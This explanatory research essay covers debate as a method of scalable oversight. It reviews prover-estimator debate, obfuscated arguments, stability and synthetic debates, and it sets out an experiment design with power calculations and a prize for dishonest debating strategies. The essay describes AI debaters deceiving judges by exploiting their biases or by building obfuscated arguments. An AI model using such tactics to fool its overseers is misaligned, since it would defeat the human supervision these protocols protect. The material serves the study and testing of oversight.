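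A trend can still be useful as a warning, because a protocol that deteriorates quickly over small capability gaps is a poor candidate for large ones. Researchers can test this extrapolation by fitting the trend to older models and predicting the results of newer ones. In the main debate data of Engels and colleagues, stronger models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge as debaters. The debater result is the relevant one for human supervisors, whose own ability won't rise with each new model. However, Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive rather than training them to, so the debaters' flat trend may not hold under the kind of search that Kenton and colleagues used.

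Engels and colleagues also studied a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This reduces the capability gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. If five independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

### Proving that honesty pays

A mathematical proof can cover strategies that no participant has thought of. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol designed to reward honesty at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The result holds even when the honest AI system has computing power similar to its opponent's.

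It assumes stability, which means roughly that tiny changes in the estimated probabilities shouldn't change an argument's conclusion. One way to achieve this is to support each smaller claim with several independent pieces of evidence, but the protocol's stand-in for human judgement can't verify that they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a self-described outsider to the field, argues that a prover could pass off related evidence as independent. A more basic objection is that a proof describes an ideal game between ideal players. Guan and Hou's models had roughly the right incentives but never came near the equilibrium.

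In reply, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by the protocol's designers, says that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If stability fails, honest experts may be unable to establish true answers, but dishonest ones should still gain nothing by lying. Experimenters can also use a proof to decide what to measure. They can check whether people judge small claims consistently, and whether training moves models toward the equilibrium, without reproducing a superhuman debate.

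### Artificial debates with known answers

Researchers can also build artificial problems, an approach that falls between fitting trends and proving theorems. These problems can be small enough to analyse completely or too large for people to debate. The picture game is a small one, and researchers calculated perfect play for it.

A newer approach, called synthetic scalable oversight, replaces arguments in words with a network of abstract claims that support or undermine one another. It defines the true answer as whatever the judge would conclude after seeing the whole network. Debaters reveal a few claims at a time, and the judge decides from those alone.

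Suppose three claims favour answer A, with weights of 4, 1 and 1, and four favour B, with weights of 2 each. The full totals are 6 for A and 8 for B, so B is correct. If each debater reveals their best claim, A wins by 4 to 2. With two claims each, A still wins, by 5 to 4, and with three each the result is a tie. Only a debate long enough to reveal all of B's claims gives the right answer. If B had one claim with a weight of 8 instead of four smaller ones, one round would be enough.

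The players don't need to understand language, so they can be very small neural networks. In a mathematical version, where agents cooperate to prove theorems, the developers trained networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters and completed dozens of training runs in minutes. They searched about 4,000 sets of rules for rewarding the agents and found one that beat every set they had designed by hand. They have so far only outlined the versions for debate.

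The example with weights also shows the main objection, which is that debate's success depends on how the evidence is distributed, and nobody knows what the full network of arguments around a real question looks like. Existing collections of mathematical proofs are a biased guide because they leave out the useless results and failed ideas that agents would have to sort through. The model's definition of truth is another problem, because a judge with a persistent bias would remain biased after seeing every claim, and the biased conclusion would count as correct under that definition.

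The best reply is to test the artificial debates against real ones. If the artificial debates produce the same ranking of protocols as experiments with people or language models on questions with known answers, their rankings for larger problems will deserve more trust. The developers consider this comparison the most important next step, but it would first require reliable laboratory rankings.

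## How would a stronger experiment be designed?

Most experiments with human judges have compared debate only with assigned consultancy, and few clearly paid judges for right answers. The design below illustrates how to do better on a modest budget. Nobody has run it, and its dollar amounts are invented.

Each judge works under one of four conditions: debate, assigned consultancy, open consultancy or no help. Judges with no help see only the question and the two answers. In the other conditions, the experts are copies of the same AI model. The 100 questions are about short stories that only the experts can read. The stories are unpublished because a judge at home could now look up a published one or ask a chatbot about it.

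The design includes open consultancy because assigning the consultant an answer to defend can make consultancy look weaker than it is, as Elasky and colleagues point out. The experimenter can set up open consultancy without training a model by having the model argue for both answers and letting a second model choose the more convincing case.

| Part | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' payment | $10 an hour, plus a chance of a $10 prize in each session, set by a price list | A judge who stays at 50% has a 62.5% chance of the prize and one who is rightly certain always wins it, so careful reading pays |
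| Experts' goal | The model writes 16 versions of each speech, and a second model picks the most convincing | A promised reward may not motivate a model, but this selection makes it more persuasive anyway |
| Sides | Drawn by lot, with every question also run the other way round | Some answers are easier to defend than others |
| Judges' condition | One condition each, assigned at random, all in the same weeks | Habits from one protocol can't carry over, and neither protocol has a head start |
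| Matching | A new story and a fresh copy of the model in each of ten sessions | The expert can't build a reputation or adapt to earlier judges |
| Format | Three rounds and 900 words in total, with questions from the judge between rounds | The three protocols then differ only in the number of experts and how they get their answers |
| Feedback | Correct answers during training, none during the ten measured sessions | Judges are practised but, like real supervisors, don't find out whether they were right |
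| Instructions | The experts are AI models trying to win, their quotations are genuine, and their answers were chosen in the stated way | Judges can weigh the arguments properly, and nobody deceives them |
| Main outcome | How often the judge picks the right answer | Earlier studies report it, and it doesn't depend on how people use a probability scale |

A within-subject design would need fewer people, but each of them would have to learn every protocol.

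Accuracy alone can make open consultancy look better than it is. In tests by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges agreed with the expert's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. But when that choice was wrong, a weak judge was right much more often in open debate. The experimenter should therefore also report how often judges accept true answers and how often they accept false ones. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter can also use the judges' probabilities for these two cases to calculate the agent score difference proposed by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues.

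Another useful figure is accuracy among confident judges, since a supervisor could act on their verdicts and send the rest for further checks. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of judges who had read a debate were right. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of the judges were that confident.

### How many judgments?

Suppose debate judges are right 84% of the time and consultancy judges 74%, as in the study by Michael and colleagues. The number of independent judgments needed in each condition is

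n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / (0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 256.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 in the first bracket corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Each judge makes ten judgments, so with a design effect of 1.45 the requirement rises to about 371 judgments per condition. Forty judges in each of the three protocols would provide 400 per protocol, which leaves some room for dropouts. Unaided judges should be right about 60% of the time, and telling 60% from 84% takes far fewer judgments, so ten judges are enough for the unaided condition, bringing the total to 130.

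Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Even if all of these had been independent, the experiment would have had only about a 46% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. Only an observed difference of about ten points or more would have been significant, so if the true advantage had been five points, any significant result in favour of debate would have at least doubled it. Two later experiments with more judgments also found an advantage of about ten points, so ten is a reasonable figure to plan with. Detecting a five-point advantage, 84% against 79%, would take about 1,365 judgments per condition.

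The power calculation has to be based on the experiment's main comparison. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people in total, but that figure was for detecting a "medium" effect in a design with ten groups. With 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, their study had 80% power to detect a difference between those two protocols only if it was at least about 21 points.

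In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving says that experiments since the OpenAI debates have lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes replied in favour of experiments that use well-trained, deeply engaged judges to test whether a protocol gives the right answer with very high reliability. An experiment designed to show a significant improvement over a baseline needs many judgments, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Barnes's objection is serious because the debate judges in this calculation would still be wrong 16% of the time. A large comparison can show which protocol is better, but testing whether that protocol is good enough requires people who try to break it.

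### A prize for breaking the protocol

The experimenters could offer $5,000 each for the best dishonest debating strategy and the best dishonest consulting strategy. Each entry would be a set of instructions or a trained model. It would have to work on stories its author had never seen, because a lie that works on only one story is little evidence about the protocol. A model trained against a judge, like the ones Kenton and colleagues studied at Google DeepMind, could enter.

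Entrants would probably start with known weaknesses, such as judges' preference for longer arguments. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute has found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

AI judges could screen the debate strategies entered in the contest, and human judges could then test the best 20 in 25 debates each. The winner will look better than it is. If all 20 strategies fooled judges 16% of the time, the luckiest would fool them in about 31% of its 25 debates. The experimenters therefore need to test the winning strategy again on new judges. Forty judges could each see five debates that use the strategy and five ordinary ones, in random order, so that they can't learn to expect it.

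Some attacks will succeed only because the honest debater hasn't seen them before, so in half of the replays, the honest debater should receive a description of the attack and practice against it. If the attack then stops working, the problem was the debater's inexperience, which training could fix, but if it still works, the problem is in the protocol.

The worst case can change the ranking of protocols or narrow the gap between them. Suppose dishonest experts win 16% of debates and 40% of consultancies on average, but the best attacks win 35% and 45%. Debate still does better, but its advantage shrinks from 24 points to 10, which a report of only the averages would not show.

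### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before the first measured session, the experimenters should publish the main comparison, the sample size, the model version and the rules for excluding data. They should also say which results would count against debate. Otherwise they could explain away a disappointing result by blaming the judges, or switch to whichever outcome looks best.

With 400 judgments per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two protocols is about plus or minus seven percentage points. If the whole interval for debate's advantage over assigned consultancy is below ten points, the experiment has failed to reproduce the earlier advantage. If open consultancy produces as many right answers as debate, and its judges catch as many wrong ones, the second expert adds nothing a developer needs.

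The most damaging result would be an attack that wins more than half of its replays against an honest debater who knows about it. Training experts under that protocol would reward them for lying, whatever its average accuracy. However, the contest cannot show that a protocol is safe, because the prize may have been too small or the entrants may have missed an attack.

### Prover-estimator debate

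Questions about stories rarely produce obfuscated arguments, so the experiment above would hardly test for them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol meant to deal with such arguments. In the July 2026 version of the paper, a debate goes roughly as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
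2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A computer draws "true" or "false" for each smaller claim from these probabilities and works out what the draw implies for the larger claim. On average, the prover gains if the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, and the estimator loses the same amount.
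5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes. In the last round, human judgement settles the claim instead of a draw.

Suppose a drug works and the prover says so, but a dishonest estimator gives the claim a 40% chance of being true. The prover calls this too low and names three independent trials, any two of which would be enough to support the claim. If the estimator admits that each trial is 90% likely to be sound, the chance that at least two are sound is 97%, and the prover collects the difference of 57 points. To stay consistent with 40%, the estimator would have to give each trial about a 43% chance of being sound. The prover then picks one trial, the judge finds it sound, and the estimator loses 57 points at higher stakes.

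Now suppose the prover is lying with an obfuscated argument of ten steps. Exactly one step is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator only has to say that each step is 90% likely to be true and that one of them must be false; it doesn't have to find the false one. If the prover picks a step and claims that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time, so it gains nothing on average.

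The estimator must be able to report that the steps can't all be true. If ten steps each have a 90% probability and are treated as independent, the probability that all of them are true is 35%, which would contradict the estimator's correct view that the argument fails.

### Arguments that survive small errors

The same defence rejects some correct arguments. If a correct proof has ten steps that must all hold, an estimator can assign each a small chance of being wrong and reject the conclusion. The guarantee for honest provers therefore holds only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

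For example, suppose nine sound studies support a drug and the conclusion follows the majority. If each study has a 10% chance of being misjudged, the conclusion changes most often when errors always occur in exactly five studies at once. It then changes 18% of the time, so ρ is 1.8. If the conclusion instead depends on every step in a chain of nine, each with the same 10% chance of error, the errors could occur one at a time and change the conclusion 90% of the time, so ρ is 9.

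An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused a mistake in its main theorem. The corrected definition uses each claim's overall probability and allows the errors to be related in any way.

Stability also affects how well an experimenter can motivate participants with money. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so the early rounds are worth much less than the last. If the last of three rounds is worth $10, an honest prover who knows the answers to all the smaller claims will gain at least 10/ρ³ dollars on average. This minimum is $1.71 when ρ is 1.8 but only 1.4 cents when ρ is 9, which is too little to make anyone think hard. A human trial should therefore use few rounds, and its questions should have several separate lines of evidence.

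Barnes suspects that most of the original examples of obfuscated arguments remain unsolved, because long proofs and other arguments in which errors accumulate are unstable. But Barnes also thinks the honest debaters at OpenAI could plausibly have built more stable arguments from independent evidence. An experiment could test this by giving honest provers the same kind of physics problems and recording how often they build such arguments.

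Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, suggests asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and showing the proof only to the experts. The experts would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau doesn't know what independent evidence would look like for such a question.

### What people can play and what needs a computer

UK AISI's agenda calls for human trials because nobody had tested the protocol when the agenda was written, and because people can stand in for language models that aren't capable enough. The small models that Guan and Hou later trained never learned to play the protocol. The agenda also asks for small trials of the experimental design.

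| Part | Who should play it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up claims and choosing one to pursue | A person | Honest provers must know the answers to their own smaller claims |
| Estimating probabilities | A person with a computer form | Three claims can be true or false in eight combinations, so a full estimate takes seven numbers |
| Drawing outcomes and checking consistency | A computer | Few people can see that three claims at 43% imply 40% for "at least two" |
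| Supplying the facts for the final claim | A teammate or AI copy who has not seen the debate | The prover can't forget the debate and might adapt the facts to it |
| Settling the final claim | A human judge | The claim must be small enough to check |

The prover and estimator also need similar knowledge. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving says we should expect a much stronger prover to find arguments the estimator can't defend against. The experimenter should therefore recruit both from the same group and give them the same materials.

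Estimators need extra practice too. In the theory, the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator then finds the best response. The proof constructs that response using the true answers, so nobody can use the same method in practice. In a human trial, each prover could write down a strategy and keep to it for five practice debates while the estimator learns to respond to it. The prover could then revise the strategy, and the estimator would practise again.

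Both should be paid in proportion to their points, since a prize for the top score would encourage gambling. The main comparison would be between the earnings of honest and dishonest provers. If dishonest provers still earn more against practised estimators, the protocol has failed for people, even if the theorem holds for ideal players.

### Changing small things on purpose

The institute also proposes an experiment to test whether small changes to the inputs alter the outcome. This matters because researchers may be unable to prove that a real argument is stable.

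The experimenter can run part of the test using only a computer, by taking the estimates from finished debates, lowering each by five points and recalculating the probability of the conclusion. If three independent claims start at 90% and any two are enough, that probability falls from 97% to 94%. If all three are necessary, it falls from 73% to 61%. An argument that turns a five-point error into a twelve-point one will produce larger errors over more rounds.

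The rest of the test needs human judges. The experimenter can reword a claim without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the evidence, or replace "four in five" with "80%", then show the original to one judge and the changed version to another. Some pairs of judges must see identical versions, because people disagree even about the same text. If pairs disagree 20% of the time when the versions are identical and 30% when one is reworded, the rewording accounts for ten percentage points. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 290 pairs in each group.

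*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates random noise in human judgement from systematic error. Asking more people reduces the noise, so a disagreement rate of 20% on identical texts may be tolerable. But it doesn't help if a certain wording pushes most people the same way, and a prover could learn to use that wording every time. The experimenter should therefore report the direction of each change as well as its size.

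### Cost, ethics and software

A judge in the main experiment would spend about five hours on training and ten sessions. At $10 an hour plus average winnings of about $8 a session, each judge would cost roughly $130. The comparison needs 130 judges, the two contests another 100 and the replays 80. Judges' pay would come to about $40,000, and the prizes would add $10,000. Staff, recruitment fees and the use of the AI models would cost extra. For comparison, the chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues paid an average of $12.24 for half an hour, including a $4 base payment and the gains from one of two games chosen at random.

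An ethics committee should review the plan, as one did for Carro and colleagues, and participants must give informed consent. Fictional stories are relatively harmless because false beliefs about their plots don't hurt anyone. If the questions are about medicine or science, the experimenter must tell judges the correct answers once the measurements are over. The contest rules should ban threats and the use of judges' personal information, even though a real deceiver might use both.

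Two free programs cover most of the technical work. oTree (Chen, Schonger and Wickens, 2016) runs interactive experiments in any web browser and is programmed in Python, which suits exact payment rules such as a price list. Deliberate Lab (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) needs no programming and lets people and language models talk in the same session. In its first 12 months of public use, 88 experimenters ran studies with 9,195 participants.

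Deliberate Lab can also move people between groups, calculate bonuses and replace someone who stops responding. Replacement matters little when all the experts are AI models, because a judge who leaves spoils only one session. But in a prover-estimator debate between people, one departure can waste the time of everyone else in the group.
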